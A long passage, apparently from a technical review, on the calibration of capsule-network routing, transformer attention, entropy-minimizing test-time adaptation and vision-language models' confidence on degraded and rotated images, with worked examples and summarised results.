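Calibration measurements for capsule networks from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, even in work about uncertain routing. In *EADR*, a 2025 conference paper, Babaei, Pham and colleagues changed the last round of dynamic routing to account for how spread out the coupling coefficients are. They subtracted a small multiple of the couplings' entropy from the summed votes, which they say reduces overly confident connections when certainty is low.

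Babaei and colleagues' method raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.22% to 85.73%, but they did not report whether the class scores became better calibrated. They also describe other recent methods that deliberately make couplings more one-sided to obtain a clearer hierarchy of parts and wholes. Researchers therefore disagree about whether one-sided couplings are a defect.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also measured the entropy of their 2020 network's scores on two kinds of images that differed from its training data, affNIST digits and pictures of clothing. They report that the entropies were consistent with a network that represents its uncertainty. But that network has no routing rounds, so we cannot learn from this result how routing rounds affect confidence.

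### An experiment that would settle the question

The most informative experiment would change the number of routing rounds in an already trained network. Researchers would train several networks with three rounds, keep their weights fixed, and classify the same original and transformed pictures using one, two, three and ten rounds in the final layer. Any earlier routing layers would stay unchanged, so the final layer would receive identical votes for each picture every time, and a change in confidence could come only from the final routing step. Paik and colleagues did something close to this with smallNORB but recorded only accuracy.

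A network trained with three rounds of routing may produce unusually short class capsules when it runs with only one. Researchers would therefore need to correct the scores separately for each number of rounds. They could use held-out, untransformed pictures to fit a curve that converts capsule length into the observed share of right answers, then apply that curve to the transformed pictures.

Suppose one round of routing then gave an accuracy of 0.80 and a mean confidence of 0.86 on transformed pictures, while three rounds gave 0.79 and 0.91. Overconfidence, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, would have doubled from 0.06 to 0.12 with the same weights and votes. If the gap instead stayed at 0.06, the extra rounds would have changed the scale of the scores without making them less reliable on transformed pictures.

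The researchers should also track a fixed set of pictures that the network gets wrong with both one and three rounds of routing, because the mean confidence over all errors can change just because there are new errors. They could report how many of these pictures gain confidence with extra rounds. They could also report the error-detection AUROC, which would show whether wrong answers become harder to tell from right ones.

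Repeating the test on networks trained with one round of routing would show whether the result depends on the number of rounds used in training. A designer choosing between the two kinds of network would still need De Marco's comparison, in which each network is tested as it was trained, but repeated over several training runs and covering all the errors. This would take little extra work, since anyone who computes a capsule network's accuracy already has the lengths of its class capsules.

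## Attention and test-time adaptation compared with routing

Transformers, the design behind most current language models and many image classifiers, combine their inputs through attention. Like routing, attention uses a softmax to turn similarities into shares, so it can favour a few inputs and neglect the rest. But it calculates the shares only once in each layer, and there is little evidence that it makes networks overconfident. Like routing, some methods for adapting a trained model to new pictures repeatedly strengthen a first guess, in their case by making the model's predictions more certain.

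### How attention works

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches. The last layer computes the class logits from this token.

An attention layer updates each vector with information from the others. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out the calculation:

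1. The layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, which gives the vector a query, a key and a value.
2. To update one vector, the layer takes the dot product of that vector's query with every key. These products are the attention scores. (Most transformers also divide them by a constant.)
3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which add up to one.
4. The layer multiplies each value by its attention weight and adds up the results.

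With two patches and attention scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Tripling the scores to 6 and 3 changes the weights to 0.95 and 0.05. The ranking of the patches is the same, but the second one now contributes little to the output.

Veličković and colleagues prove that the gap between the highest and lowest attention score cannot exceed a limit set by the size of the query and key matrices and the length of the vectors. Transformers usually keep the vectors at a similar length, so a layer can concentrate on a few inputs only if training has made the matrices large. Large weights in the output layer similarly widen the gaps between class logits.

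### One pass instead of several rounds

| | Attention | Dynamic routing |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between | a query and a key | a vote and a higher capsule's output |
| Shares add up to one over | the inputs | the higher capsules |
| Passes per layer | one | usually three |
| Does the output change the shares in the same layer? | no | yes |

Attention divides weight among patches and uses their weighted average to update a token. All the class logits are computed from that token, so an attention weight doesn't directly take support away from any class. Routing divides each lower capsule's vote among the higher capsules, so in the last layer a class gains support at the expense of other classes.

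The missing feedback matters more for confidence. Suppose an attention layer kept a running total of its scores, as dynamic routing does, and the similarities stayed at 2 and 1. The totals would be 4 and 2 in the second round and 6 and 3 in the third, so the larger weight would grow from 0.73 to 0.88 and then 0.95. A real attention layer computes its weights only once, so the larger weight stays at 0.73. The next layer computes new weights from the updated vectors and may favour the same patch again, but it uses different matrices and could equally well favour another.

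*Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing* (Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) combines attention with routing. Its network measures agreement by a dot product, as attention does, but applies the softmax over the higher capsules and repeats the procedure, as dynamic routing does. Unlike dynamic routing, it recalculates the agreements in every round instead of adding them up, and it normalizes each higher capsule's output so that the output does not become longer when the capsule receives more votes. Both differences could weaken the feedback.

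This network's accuracy tended to rise with the number of rounds, while dynamic routing's fell slightly. The network reached 95.14% on CIFAR-10, about the same as an 18-layer ResNet with six times as many parameters. Without the normalization, accuracy dropped sharply, and after five rounds the network gave every class the same score, so a routing loop can also end in no confidence at all. Tsai and colleagues did not measure calibration.

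### How a misleading patch raises the wrong logit

An attention weight determines how much of a patch's value reaches the class token, and the effect on confidence depends on what that value contains. Suppose a picture of a car has two patches, one showing the bonnet and the other an odd reflection. At full weight, the bonnet patch would raise the logit for "car" by 2 relative to "truck", and the reflection patch would raise the logit for "truck" by 4 relative to "car".

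| Weight on bonnet | Weight on reflection | Logit gap, car minus truck | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 | car | 0.60 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | −2.39 | truck | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | −3.72 | truck | 0.98 |

If a transformation makes the reflection match the query better than the bonnet does, the network changes its answer and becomes more confident. Sharper attention raises that confidence further. The same sharpening would help if it favoured the bonnet, where a weight of 0.95 would give "car" a confidence of 0.85.

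However, a high attention weight does not imply high confidence in a class. If both patches raised the score for "truck" by only 0.2, the network's confidence would be 0.55, even with 95% of the weight on one patch. If both raised it by 4, confidence would be 0.98 with equal weights. The weights measure how much each patch contributes to the average, but not which class it supports or how strongly. A single weight is even less informative about the final score in a real transformer, which has many layers, several sets of attention weights in each, and other operations in between.

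### Attempts to calibrate attention

In *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) attribute overconfidence in transformers to the dot product used in attention. A function is Lipschitz if a change in its input never changes its output by more than a fixed multiple of that change. Dot-product attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

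An example with three single-number inputs, 0, c and −c, shows why. Each input serves as its own query, key and value. The first input has a score of 0 with every input, so its weights are equal and its output is 0. Moving it slightly away from 0 shifts weight towards c or −c, and the output moves 2c²/3 + 1/3 times as far as the input. This multiple is 1 for c = 1 and 67 for c = 10, and it grows without limit as c increases.

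Ye and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance and rescaled it to limit this sensitivity. They compared four attention formulas in otherwise identical networks at about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Attention formula | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.066 | 0.580 |
| Squared distance | 0.048 | 0.582 |
| Scaled cosine | 0.028 | 0.626 |
| Ye and colleagues | 0.018 | 0.538 |

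This is the most direct evidence that the attention formula affects calibration, but the team reports the best test values reached during training, which a user without test labels could not select. ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the table alone does not show that confidence fell. The scaled-cosine formula more than halved the ECE but made the negative log-likelihood worse.

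The theoretical argument is also limited. Pixel values are bounded and transformers normalize their vectors, so the inputs to attention cannot grow indefinitely in practice. An upper limit on sensitivity does not make confidence fall when it should. If a small rotation makes a right answer wrong, a network whose output barely changes may stay confident. Ye and colleagues recognize that a lower limit is also needed, but they derive only upper limits for their layers.

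They also tested whether a six-layer transformer's uncertainty separated familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers. The AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.76 to 0.85. The full method can include a different output layer, so the change in attention may not explain the whole gain. They did not test rotated or blurred copies of familiar pictures.

In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026) modified attention in BERT, a language model that classifies text. They ran the model ten times with randomly chosen units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and measured how much each word's vector varied. They then multiplied the attention scores by exp(−λu), where u is the variation and λ sets the strength of the correction. In their default version, all scores for a given query have the same factor, so the change works like a higher temperature for that query. For example,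 a factor of 0.5 turns scores of 2 and 1 into 1 and 0.5, and the attention weights become 0.62 and 0.38.

| Method | Mean ECE over three text tasks |
|---|---|
| Unmodified BERT | 0.107 |
| Modified attention | 0.096 |
| Monte Carlo dropout without modified attention (three versions) | 0.089, 0.101 and 0.116 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.037 |
| Modified attention and temperature scaling | 0.038 |

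The modified attention reduced the average error by 10%, but increased it on one of the three tasks. It did better than two of the three versions of ordinary Monte Carlo dropout and worse than the third. Temperature scaling with a single temperature did much better and needed almost no extra computation, whereas the modified model took about 23 times as long to run. Hossain and colleagues present their method as a complement to temperature scaling that also identifies unstable words. Their results are weak evidence that attention was the main source of the miscalibration.

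*Calibration Attention* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that uses the final class token to predict a separate temperature for each image. The model divides the class logits by this temperature, and both networks train together. Despite the method's name, the attention formula is unchanged. On CIFAR-100, with the same loss function, the added network lowered a ViT's ECE from 6.89% to 4.09%. When ordinary temperature scaling was also applied to both versions, ECE was 3.49% without the added network and 1.49% with it.

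High-confidence errors also fell, by 18% in a ViT and 71% in a Swin transformer. But with one of the other loss functions, the ECE of a ViT on a reduced version of ImageNet rose from 2.45% to 13.57%, though temperature scaling afterwards brought it down to 1.34%. The standard ViT could barely distinguish degraded CIFAR-10 pictures from clean ones, with an AUROC of 53%, which the added temperature network raised to 62%.

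These improvements come from correcting the output, so they don't show that attention is the cause. Liang and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, and the results are hard to reconcile with a general problem with attention. With standard training on CIFAR-100, ECE was 18.0% for a 50-layer ResNet, 13.1% for the ViT and 3.5% for the Swin transformer. On CIFAR-10, the ViT had a higher ECE than the ResNet, and the Swin transformer had a lower one.

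### Transformers that are not overconfident

The vision transformers that Minderer and colleagues found to be well calibrated also lost calibration more slowly than most other model families on degraded ImageNet images. The same was true of MLP-Mixer, which has neither attention nor convolutions, so these results do not show that attention produces good calibration.

The amount of training data did not explain the differences either. Minderer and colleagues trained versions of a 50-layer ResNet on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images before adapting them to ImageNet. After temperature scaling, all three had an ECE between 0.018 and 0.019. They concluded that architecture matters a lot and suspected that the way a network handles spatial relations contributes.

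Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* that transformers could be underconfident. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, mean confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy for a ViT and 6.2 points below for a Swin transformer. Among convolutional networks, it was 4.1 points above accuracy for a ResNet and 2.8 points above for MobileNetV2.

Kim and colleagues had to change pictures more to fool the transformers than to fool the convolutional networks. This seemed to conflict with the transformers' low confidence, which suggests that a picture lies close to a decision boundary, where a small change should alter the label.

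To find out why, they altered each picture in 50 equal steps along a direction chosen to increase the network's error, and tracked the features just before the output layer. In the convolutional networks, the features moved in a nearly straight line. In the transformers, the features of some pictures turned sharply during the first few steps and took a longer path to the boundary. Adding a little random noise beforehand made the path straighter, and a much smaller alteration then changed the label. The boundary was already close, which fits the low confidence.

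*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington et al., 2023) also reports curved representations in transformers. The outputs of a standard ViT followed a more curved path than the pixels, and a ViT trained without labels had a somewhat straighter output. But curvature alone does not determine whether confidence is too high or too low.

With this geometry, a curved path may keep a rotated picture's label unchanged for longer, but a small unrelated disturbance could move the picture close to the boundary. Kim and colleagues mainly followed directions designed to cause errors, so it remains unclear how features move under rotation.

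Attention is only one source of the curvature. Each attention score is the product of two quantities that both depend on the picture, so changing the picture steadily does not change the scores steadily. The softmax adds more curvature. But Kim and colleagues found that activation functions, which transform single numbers between layers, contributed most. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with the same activation function and normalization as transformers, behaved like a transformer. A small transformer trained on a convolutional network's answers became overconfident and easier to fool, although it still used attention.

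Training methods could explain part of the difference in confidence. Label smoothing, for instance, lowers confidence scores regardless of architecture. Kim and colleagues left the effects of training methods to future work.

### Attention spread over many items

There is also a mathematical limit on how sharply attention can focus. Veličković and colleagues prove that if the attention scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight must shrink towards zero as the number of items grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no weight among n items can exceed exp(δ)/n. The largest weight possible occurs when one item has the highest score and all the others have the lowest:

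largest weight = exp(δ) / (exp(δ) + n − 1)

The team measured δ in the language model Gemma 2B while it processed about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of computer code. The average over its sets of attention weights was 5.69, and the maximum was 14.78. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Number of items | Largest weight, δ = 5.69 | Largest weight, δ = 14.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 197 | 0.60 | 0.9999 |
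| 4,000 | 0.07 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.72 |

A ViT that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 16-by-16-pixel patches has 197 items to attend to (196 patches and a class token). With a typical δ from Gemma, one patch could still have most of the attention weight. Rotating the picture does not add patches, so the theorem does not imply that attention gets flatter on rotated pictures.

Flat attention also does not guarantee low confidence. If all the patches favour "truck", their plain average favours it too. Flattening is harmful when the answer depends on a single item. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention picked out that item clearly at those sizes, but spread over more and more items as they repeatedly doubled the set size. Forcing all the weight onto the highest-scoring item is not a safe fix, because in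 larger sets that item may be the wrong one.

### Confidence across the layers of language models

A transformer does not have to grow more confident with every layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) measured the confidence of several language models after each layer as the models answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers applied each model's own output step to that layer's representation, as if the model had to answer at that point.

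In Phi-2, a small language model, accuracy started to rise at about layer 22 and settled by about layer 26. Calibration error kept growing until about layer 28 as the model became overconfident, then fell part of the way back over the last few layers, while accuracy hardly changed. Two Llama models and a Mistral model showed similar trends.

Joshi and colleagues then averaged the directions in which the last three layers changed Phi-2's representation. Adding a small amount of this average direction lowered calibration error without reducing accuracy, and a direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects. It did not carry over to Mistral or Llama 2.

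The experiment does not separate attention from the other operations in each layer, so it cannot show which of them raised or lowered confidence. It also used only questions with fixed answer options. An earlier study that Joshi and colleagues discuss found the reverse pattern in convolutional image networks, where calibration was best in the middle layers and worse at the end.

### Entropy minimization brings the feedback back

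The pictures a model receives in use are unlabelled, so it cannot learn directly from its errors on them. Some methods for test-time adaptation adjust the model to lower the entropy of its own predictions. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability, so these methods favour confident predictions.

With two classes, let z be the gap between the logits and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) the probability of the first class. The entropy is

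H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. Since p itself changes with z at a rate of p(1 − p), the gradient is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Minimization moves z in the opposite direction, by a step proportional to z p(1 − p). The formula does not include the true label, and the step moves z further from zero whether z is positive or negative, so the gap widens.

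Suppose a picture of a 1 has a logit gap of 0.4 in favour of "7". Applying the formula directly to the gap, with a step size of 1, gives:

| Steps | Logit gap for "7" | Confidence in "7" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 3.61 | 0.97 |

The push is strongest at a confidence of about 0.82 and weak near 0.5 and 1. Moderately confident predictions therefore change fastest, including some that a user might otherwise have double-checked.

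The same thing happens with more classes. The gradient of the entropy H with respect to the logit of class k is −pₖ(log pₖ + H), so a descent step raises the logits of classes whose probability is above exp(−H) and lowers the rest. The most probable class is never below this threshold. For the scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the first section, the threshold is 0.44, so the step raises only the leading class's logit.

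Dynamic routing also tends to strengthen whichever answer is already ahead, but it resets its coupling coefficients for each image. Test-time adaptation changes the model's parameters, and those changes also affect later images unless someone resets them.

### Tent and the benefit of shared parameters

Entropy minimization can improve accuracy, not just strengthen existing answers, because many pictures share the same parameters. In *Tent* (2021), Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues adapted a network to batches of unlabelled test pictures. They recalculated the averages and spreads that its normalization layers use, then adjusted the scale and shift of each feature in those layers to reduce entropy over the batch.

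A simplified example shows how shared parameters can correct an error. Four pictures of a 1 have logit gaps of 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3 in favour of "1", so the network mislabels the last one. Suppose the only adjustable parameter is a number added to all four gaps. With a step size of 1, the pictures change this number by 0.22, 0.21, 0.19 and −0.07, a total of 0.55. This raises the fourth gap to 0.25, so the network now labels that picture correctly.

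If the fourth picture had really been a 7, the same step would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Tent therefore depends on most of the confident predictions in a batch being right. Wang and colleagues observed that lower-entropy predictions tended to have fewer errors on degraded pictures. They also pointed out that a network can trivially minimize the entropy of a single prediction by giving the leading class all the probability.

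On corrupted ImageNet images, Tent reduced the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating the normalization statistics alone. Minimizing entropy therefore corrected more errors than it caused. But it also made the network more confident in the wrong answers it didn't change, which the error rate doesn't measure.

### Tuning a prompt on transformed copies

Test-time prompt tuning adapts a model to a single picture. Shu, Nie and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for CLIP, a model that labels pictures by comparing them with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". The method makes 63 randomly cropped copies of the picture. From these and the original, it keeps the 10% whose predictions have the lowest entropy and averages their scores. It then adjusts the numerical representation of the words around the class name to lower the entropy of this average. The method resets the prompt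 before the next picture.

The average prediction has low entropy only if the predictions for the copies agree and each one is confident. An adaptation step can therefore make the predictions more consistent, which is the aim, or only make them more confident. Shu and colleagues reported an average accuracy gain of 3.6 percentage points on variants of ImageNet.

Selecting the low-entropy copies is sensible if confident copies are usually right, but it could discard a useful warning. For example, the rotated 1's confidence dips where its label changes to "7". If the copies were rotations, the method would drop those near the dip and keep the confident ones on either side. If two of the kept copies scored 0.99 for "7" and one scored 0.99 for "1", the average for "7" would be 0.66, and the next step would raise it. Shu and colleagues used crops instead of rotations, so this example is hypothetical.

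*C-TPT* (Yoon et al., 2024) measured how much prompt tuning harms calibration. Prompt tuning raised the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model with a vision transformer from about 67% to 69%, but also raised its ECE from about 2% to 11%. Temperature scaling could not correct this, because it needs labelled images, which are not available in this setting. However, the paper found that prompts gave better calibration when the text representations of the classes were farther apart. Adding a term that spreads them out lowered ECE to about 3% and kept most of the accuracy gain.

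In *O-TPT* (2025), Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues argued that distance alone was not enough and pushed the text representations towards right angles with one another. They reported lower calibration error than C-TPT. Both methods keep the entropy objective and add a second one to limit its effect.

Researchers have since applied entropy minimization to language models. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on mathematics, physics and programming problems without using labelled answers. A model can benefit if it already assigns more probability to right answers than to wrong ones. On problems where its most probable answer is wrong, the same training makes that answer more probable still.

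## Confidence of vision-language models on degraded and rotated images

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes, so it has no class score to use as its confidence. Researchers derive a score from the answer text or from the network's internal activations, and the result depends on which they use. In several tests, the confidence that models stated in words hardly fell as images got worse. In one small model, the probabilities of the answer words separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, but they failed when the images were nearly dark.

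### Reading confidence from an answer in words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Token confidence is an average of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the ordinary mean is 0.65 and the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.60.

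Stated confidence is a number, such as "90%", that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. Users can get it even from commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. Probed confidence comes from a probe, a small separate classifier trained on questions with known answers to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

Token confidence measures how predictable the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a model given an image of a sofa might assign a probability of 0.5 to "sofa" and 0.45 to "couch". Its token confidence is 0.5, although the two correct answers have a total probability of 0.95. If the model wrongly identifies a bridge as "Golden Gate Bridge", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.99 and 0.99 for the three words, its mean token confidence is 0.79 because the last two words are easy to predict after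 the first.

A model's stated confidence is also generated text, so the model may have learned to write a stock number regardless of the image. A probe avoids this problem, but it depends on its training examples and may work less well on other kinds of questions or images.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) show that a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same. They tested seven confidence readings, including token confidence and several probes, on ordinary images in four open models. The median AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across models and question sets.

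### Stated confidence on corrupted images

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested the commercial models GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They used 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 deliberately tricky ones and 13 counting tasks. They added noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression to the images at five levels and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

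On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the images got worse, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. All three models were overconfident at every level of corruption. On the tricky questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly. A linear fit to the corruption level explained 68% to 95% of the variation in expected calibration error (ECE), although each line was fitted to only a handful of averages from at most 29 images.

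In one example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With mild noise added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. Claude's confidence fell when a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was blurred, but not enough. At one point it placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy, and its stated confidence never went below 60%.

The models sometimes refused to answer when an image was badly corrupted, which is sensible if there is little left to see. Borszukovszki and colleagues counted a refusal as neither right nor wrong and recorded no confidence for it. The averages at high levels of corruption therefore cover fewer images than those at low levels, and probably easier ones. Under defocus blur, GPT-4V refused far more often than the other models and also had the lowest ECE.

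### Two thousand answers in one bin

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) measured token confidence in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The model was compressed to 4 bits per weight. On 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, every answer had a confidence of at least 0.9. The mean confidence was 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.443.

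Erol cautions that the short answers may explain part of this. A VQAv2 answer is often a single word, and a model trained to follow instructions may give its top word a probability near 1 whether or not that word is correct. However, the model's confidence was also above 0.9 on all 2,000 image captions it wrote, which are longer, so short answers are probably not the whole explanation.

The VQAv2 confidence scores of the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M fell across several bins. The model was less accurate, at 47.8%, but its ECE was 0.228. On captions it was underconfident, with scores mostly between 0.37 and 0.63 although 92.2% of the captions counted as correct. The test for correctness was lenient, because a caption passed if it shared one content word with the reference caption.

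Erol concludes that a constant confidence near 0.999 cannot help a user decide which answers to accept. A threshold below the lowest score would indeed accept every answer, but scores that fall in a single bin may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If right answers scored 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.998, the ECE would hardly change and the error-detection AUROC would be 1.

Erol blurred 100 images that both models had answered correctly, and each model then got three wrong. But Erol measured confidence only on unblurred images, so the study also does not show how this confidence changes when images are degraded.

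### Stated and token confidence in the same model

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two readings on the same answers from Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which each have about 2 billion parameters. The models had to pick the right name for each of 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, including low light, glare, motion blur and tilts of up to 20 degrees, each at three levels.

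Qwen2-VL-2B's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its token confidence usually ranked errors much better than its stated confidence did. The table shows the conditions with at least seven errors, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Degradation | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) | 0.91 (0.80–0.98) |
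| Medium low light | 0.92 | 0.61 (0.43–0.79) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 (0.50–0.75) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Strong loss of resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 (0.30–0.70) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
| Strong low light | 0.22 | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.62 (0.48–0.75) |

Ferdous also reports an AUROC of 0.92 for token confidence on undegraded photographs, compared with 0.49 for stated confidence. But the model was 99% accurate on those photographs, so each figure depends on where a single error ranks by confidence. The results for medium low light, motion blur and lost resolution are firmer evidence, because they rest on seven or eight errors and the intervals for the two confidence measures do not overlap.

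In strong low light, accuracy dropped from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and token confidence by 0.057. Token confidence was also no longer better than stated confidence at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its token confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.54). SmolVLM rarely stated a usable confidence value, so the comparison between stated and token confidence rests on one model and one prompt.

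Temperature scaling worsened calibration in strong low light, where it was already poorest. On undegraded photographs, the model was underconfident, with stated confidence near 0.90 and 99% accuracy. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5, which raises a score of 0.90 to about 0.99. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. In strong low light, the same temperature raises a score of 0.87 to about 0.98, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

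### Noise, hidden details and harder questions

Token confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy even when the image is not degraded. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on illustrated mathematics problems, and the model solved about 23% of them. The paper computed confidence from the most probable tokens at every step of the reasoning and answer. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.55, close to chance, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 65%.

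In one study, researchers added more and more noise to the part of the image that mattered for the answer. The model's accuracy dropped sharply, but its confidence stayed nearly flat. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of clean and noisy images, rewarding it more when its confidence differed between the two images and when it was confident in right answers and unconfident in wrong ones.

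| Change to the image | Change in confidence, before training | Change in confidence, after training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 | 66.2% | 63.8% |
| Occlusion | −0.24 | −1.13 | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| Viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 65.4% | 63.1% |

The changes are averages of log-probabilities, not percentage points. Training made confidence fall several times as far when Du and colleagues degraded an image, but ECE improved by at most 2.5 points. A model can therefore learn to lower its confidence on degraded images and still be almost as overconfident as before.

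Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar idea for stated confidence. Their training penalizes a model if its confidence on a corrupted image is not far enough below its confidence on the clean one, and the required gap grows as the corruption gets worse. A second penalty applies if a wrong answer to a question gets about as much confidence as a right answer to the same question. In three open models, the two penalties together lowered the average ECE by 11% to 14% compared with training that only rewarded right answers.

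Most of that gain was a general reduction in overconfidence. Before the new training, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE rose from 0.323 on clean images to 0.340 on severely corrupted ones. Afterward, it rose from 0.270 to 0.294, a slightly larger increase. Corruption reduced this model's accuracy by only one or two points, so even a well-calibrated confidence score would have fallen only slightly. Many questions may be answerable from the text or coarse features of the picture.

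### Rotated images

There is less evidence on rotation, and none of it shows how confidence changes as a picture turns from upright to upside down. Ferdous tilted photographs by at most 20 degrees. Qwen2-VL-2B was still 99% accurate at that angle, so it was appropriate that its stated confidence did not change.

*RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify an image as upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 99% of upright images, 51% of those turned by 90 degrees, 5% at 180 degrees and 9% at 270 degrees. Larger commercial models also struggled. With a rotation grid as an aid, GPT-4o identified 93% of upside-down images but only 19% of those turned by 270 degrees, and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 57% and 7%, respectively.

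These figures measure accuracy, but they are also relevant to confidence. A model that mistakes an upside-down photograph for an upright one has no basis for lowering its confidence because of the rotation. Its confidence could still fall for another reason, such as the objects being hard to recognize.

Rotating an image can also change how a model describes it. For the master's thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models...*, Mithila (2026) gave the open model Gemma-3 rotated copies of a few photographs. The model's descriptions of people's apparent gender and surroundings changed, and in one case it described an elderly man as an animal. Mithila did not measure the model's confidence in these descriptions, and a few selected photographs cannot show how common such errors are.

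### Separating what a model sees from how it reasons

A wrong answer about a picture may come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning about a correct reading. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state a separate confidence for each. The model first describes the picture, then reasons about it, and gives both parts a score. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the visual score v and the reasoning score r:

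overall confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

For v = 0.3 and r = 0.9, this gives 0.45, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.60. A low score for either part therefore lowers the result more than it would lower the ordinary mean.

The training reward includes −(c − a)², where c is the overall confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right with probability p, it gets the highest average reward by setting c equal to p. The visual score needs its own target, but the training data do not record whether the model read each picture correctly.

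Xiao and colleagues estimate that target by hiding 80% of the image patches and measuring how much the model's word probabilities change. If they hardly change, the model probably based its description more on what is usually true than on the picture. The researchers also treat low entropy in the description as a sign of certainty. On 1,500 descriptions judged by another model, Gemini 3 Pro, the estimate separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746.

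The gains over thirteen sets of questions were large:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.421 | 0.098 | 0.524 | 0.763 | 0.516 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.401 | 0.071 | 0.553 | 0.764 | 0.610 | 0.761 |

Much of the improvement came from a kind of training that existing methods also use, the best of which reached an ECE of 0.167 for the smaller model. Asking the model for two scores instead of one, without a target for the visual score, left the ECE almost unchanged at 0.164. Adding the target lowered it to 0.121, and penalizing visually uncertain words more strongly in wrong answers lowered it to 0.098.

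Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from one set of problems. The original 4-billion-parameter model's average confidence fell only from 0.926 to 0.698, while the trained model's fell from 0.834 to 0.218. The trained model could thus detect a missing image, which is much easier than detecting that blur has erased one detail.

### Does stated confidence depend on the reasoning?

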